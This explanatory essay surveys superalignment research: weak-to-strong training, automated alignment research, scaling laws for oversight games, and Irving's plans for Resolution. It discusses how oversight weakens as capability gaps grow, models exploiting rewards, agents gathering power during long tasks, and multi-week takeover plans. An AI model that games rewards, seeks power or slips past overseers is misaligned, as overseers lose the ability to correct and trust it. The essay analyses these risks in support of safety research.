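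When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered around half the performance gap between the two models. Burns and colleagues then encouraged it to be confident in its own answers even when the labels contradicted them, and it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. This is probably because GPT-4 already had most of the ability from pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. It recovered much less of the gap when trained as a reward model to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer.

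Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways the experiment was easier than the real problem. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text in which people did these tasks correctly, and no such text exists for superhuman work. A superintelligence might also predict human errors very easily, and so become a human simulator like the one in the SmartVault example.

Researchers can calculate this measure only if they have correct labels for comparison. It is also an average, so it does not show how the student's mistakes are distributed. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the supervisor gets 600 right, the ceiling is 900 and the student gets 840, which recovers 80% of the gap. The student still makes 60 mistakes that better labels would have prevented. They do little harm if scattered, but much more if all 60 are of one kind that the judge always approves.

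### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on reward modelling and worked on the weak-to-strong research, thinks that people may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he proposed building a system just capable enough to do alignment research and aligned enough for people to trust its results. That system would then help align the next one. He thought people could supervise it because evaluating research is generally easier than producing it.

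Anthropic, where Leike now works, tried a version of this in April 2026. It gave AI agents the weak-to-strong problem and let them invent methods, run experiments and share results. On small models, the agents recovered nearly the whole gap, while human researchers had recovered about a quarter. But the agents' best method made no clear difference when Anthropic tried it at production scale.

The problem suited automation unusually well because a program could score each attempt. Even so, methods scored well if they worked for one pair of small models, and only a test at a larger scale showed that they didn't transfer. If the agents had been working on superintelligence, nobody could have run the larger test beforehand.

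Irving makes a similar objection. He told 80,000 Hours that agents can run many experiments on reducing reward hacking in today's models and improve steadily by that measure, but they can't learn from these experiments when the methods will stop working. He thinks companies will find forms of scalable oversight that do well in tests and will keep making models more capable, though they may have unknowingly picked the wrong forms.

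Paul Christiano, who helped invent both RLHF and debate, seems to expect developers to rely on AI systems as researchers anyway. He spoke as a private citizen in an interview published in November 2026, soon after he joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems find the solution while rapidly improving one another. Christiano also put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down.

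Even if each of several approaches is more likely to fail than succeed, there could still be a good chance that at least one works. If three approaches each had a 40% chance and succeeded or failed independently, at least one would work 78% of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because character training, critiques and automated research all depend at some point on someone recognising good work, and one failure of judgement could make all three fail.

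### How fast oversight weakens

Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one it loses.

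They fitted each model's skill at a game to its general ability. In their account, skill rises with ability only between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a model is too weak to play at all, and on the upper one it plays so well that more ability makes no difference. If people or trusted models can reach a task's upper plateau, an opponent gains no further advantage from being more capable than they are. Checking whether a quotation appears in a document is such a task, but deciding whether a research plan is sound may not be.

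Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

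The chances were even lower for larger gaps. Working in stages helps because each gap is smaller, but every stage has to succeed. If each of four stages worked 85% of the time, all four would succeed 52% of the time.

How often the overseer wins depends partly on each game's rules, which a developer can change, as Google DeepMind did when it limited the length of critiques. These percentages therefore shouldn't be read as the odds for a real system. The decline is harder to dismiss because it appeared in four quite different games. It fits Irving's expectation of trouble, although it looks gradual rather than sudden.

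### Training on longer tasks

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods for weaknesses, thinks current models are mostly well aligned but doesn't find this very reassuring. He argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that developers haven't yet faced the hard parts of the problem, such as supervising systems more capable than themselves. He was particularly worried that reinforcement learning on long, real-world tasks could select for agents that seek power.

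Suppose developers reward an agent for the profit a company makes over a year. Whatever the company sells, an agent that collects money, contacts and permissions in the first month will usually do better than one that doesn't. The person judging the agent sees a good result at the end of the year, but would have to review a year of decisions to find out how the agent got it.

80,000 Hours reminded Irving of a more hopeful argument from Rohin Shah. Shah argued that companies will mostly train models on tasks that take a week, or perhaps a month, and that training won't teach models to try to take over the world because nobody can do it in that time. Irving called this "completely wrong", because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week. A model could write the plan in one week and carry it out over the following weeks.

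How well this would work depends on how reliably the model corrects its own errors. If a five-year plan has a 1% chance each week of a mistake that ruins it, it has a 7% chance of lasting all 260 weeks. If the weekly chance is 0.1%, the plan succeeds 77% of the time. Developers are trying hard to make models more reliable over long tasks because customers want that. Irving's reply is about what models would be able to do, so Shah's argument may still be right about what they want, because training on short tasks gives no direct reward for a takeover.

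### What Resolution means to do

Irving thinks researchers need a way to learn about superintelligence before it exists. Companies do this by experimenting on the most capable models they have. Resolution plans to do it in two other ways, by running small experiments that reproduce a difficulty expected later and by building mathematical models of a very capable system.

Current models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. An experiment on current models therefore provides little evidence about long debates between superintelligent ones. A theorist can describe such debates on paper and ask whether a given set of rules would lead to correct verdicts. Irving said no present method has a proof that it would, even in a simplified setting.

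Resolution is starting with learning theory, complexity theory, scalable oversight, personas, philosophy and agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, including about themselves). Irving guesses that some mixture of personas, scalable oversight and understanding how models change during training will work, but he doesn't want the organisation to depend on it. He expects AI to speed up theory more than other alignment research, because a computer can check a proof, and expects that people would mostly look for the right definitions.

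This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves people with the difficult task of judging whether the mathematical model resembles a real superintelligence. A proof shows only that a method works in the model. Irving hopes the mathematics will turn out to be shallow, since a deep theory would take decades.

He also considers negative results useful. If Resolution shows that some form of oversight must fail, companies can avoid it, and governments have a stronger reason to slow down. He said that methods that work might be two to ten times slower than those that don't, and that a company in a race would find it hard to accept the slower pace without some coordination.

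### What could change someone's mind

Most of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate on systems weaker than a superintelligence:

| Point of disagreement | An observation that would move one side |
|---|---|
| Whether good behaviour carries over to work that people can't judge | Researchers train models only on problems that a weak judge can follow, then test them on harder ones with known answers. A sudden drop in honesty at the judge's limit would count against the bet on generalisation. No drop over several generations of models would count against Irving's distrust. |
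| Whether heavy training destroys good traits | A model keeps the same character through long reinforcement learning on tasks where power is useful. This should reassure Hubinger, provided that the model didn't know it was in a test. |
| Whether opposing models favour the truth | Two models argue for dozens of turns about questions with known answers. If the honest side wins more often as both become more capable, Irving's hope looks better. If long arguments that nobody can refute begin to win, it looks worse. |
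| Whether AI systems can do the remaining research | Methods that agents develop on small models repeatedly work at production scale. This would support Leike, and another failure like Anthropic's would support Irving. |
| Whether the target is wide enough to hit | Researchers start many training runs from slightly different models and let each generation help to train the next. If most runs end up behaving well, Yudkowsky's position becomes harder to hold. If small differences at the start grow, Irving's does. |

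Yudkowsky could accept every favourable result in this table and still say that a superintelligence will differ from the systems in the tests. Irving would partly agree, since he draws weaker conclusions from current models than most people at the companies do. But he does count some of the models' behaviour as evidence, such as the fact that models already in use still exploit rewards even though developers have tried hard to stop them.
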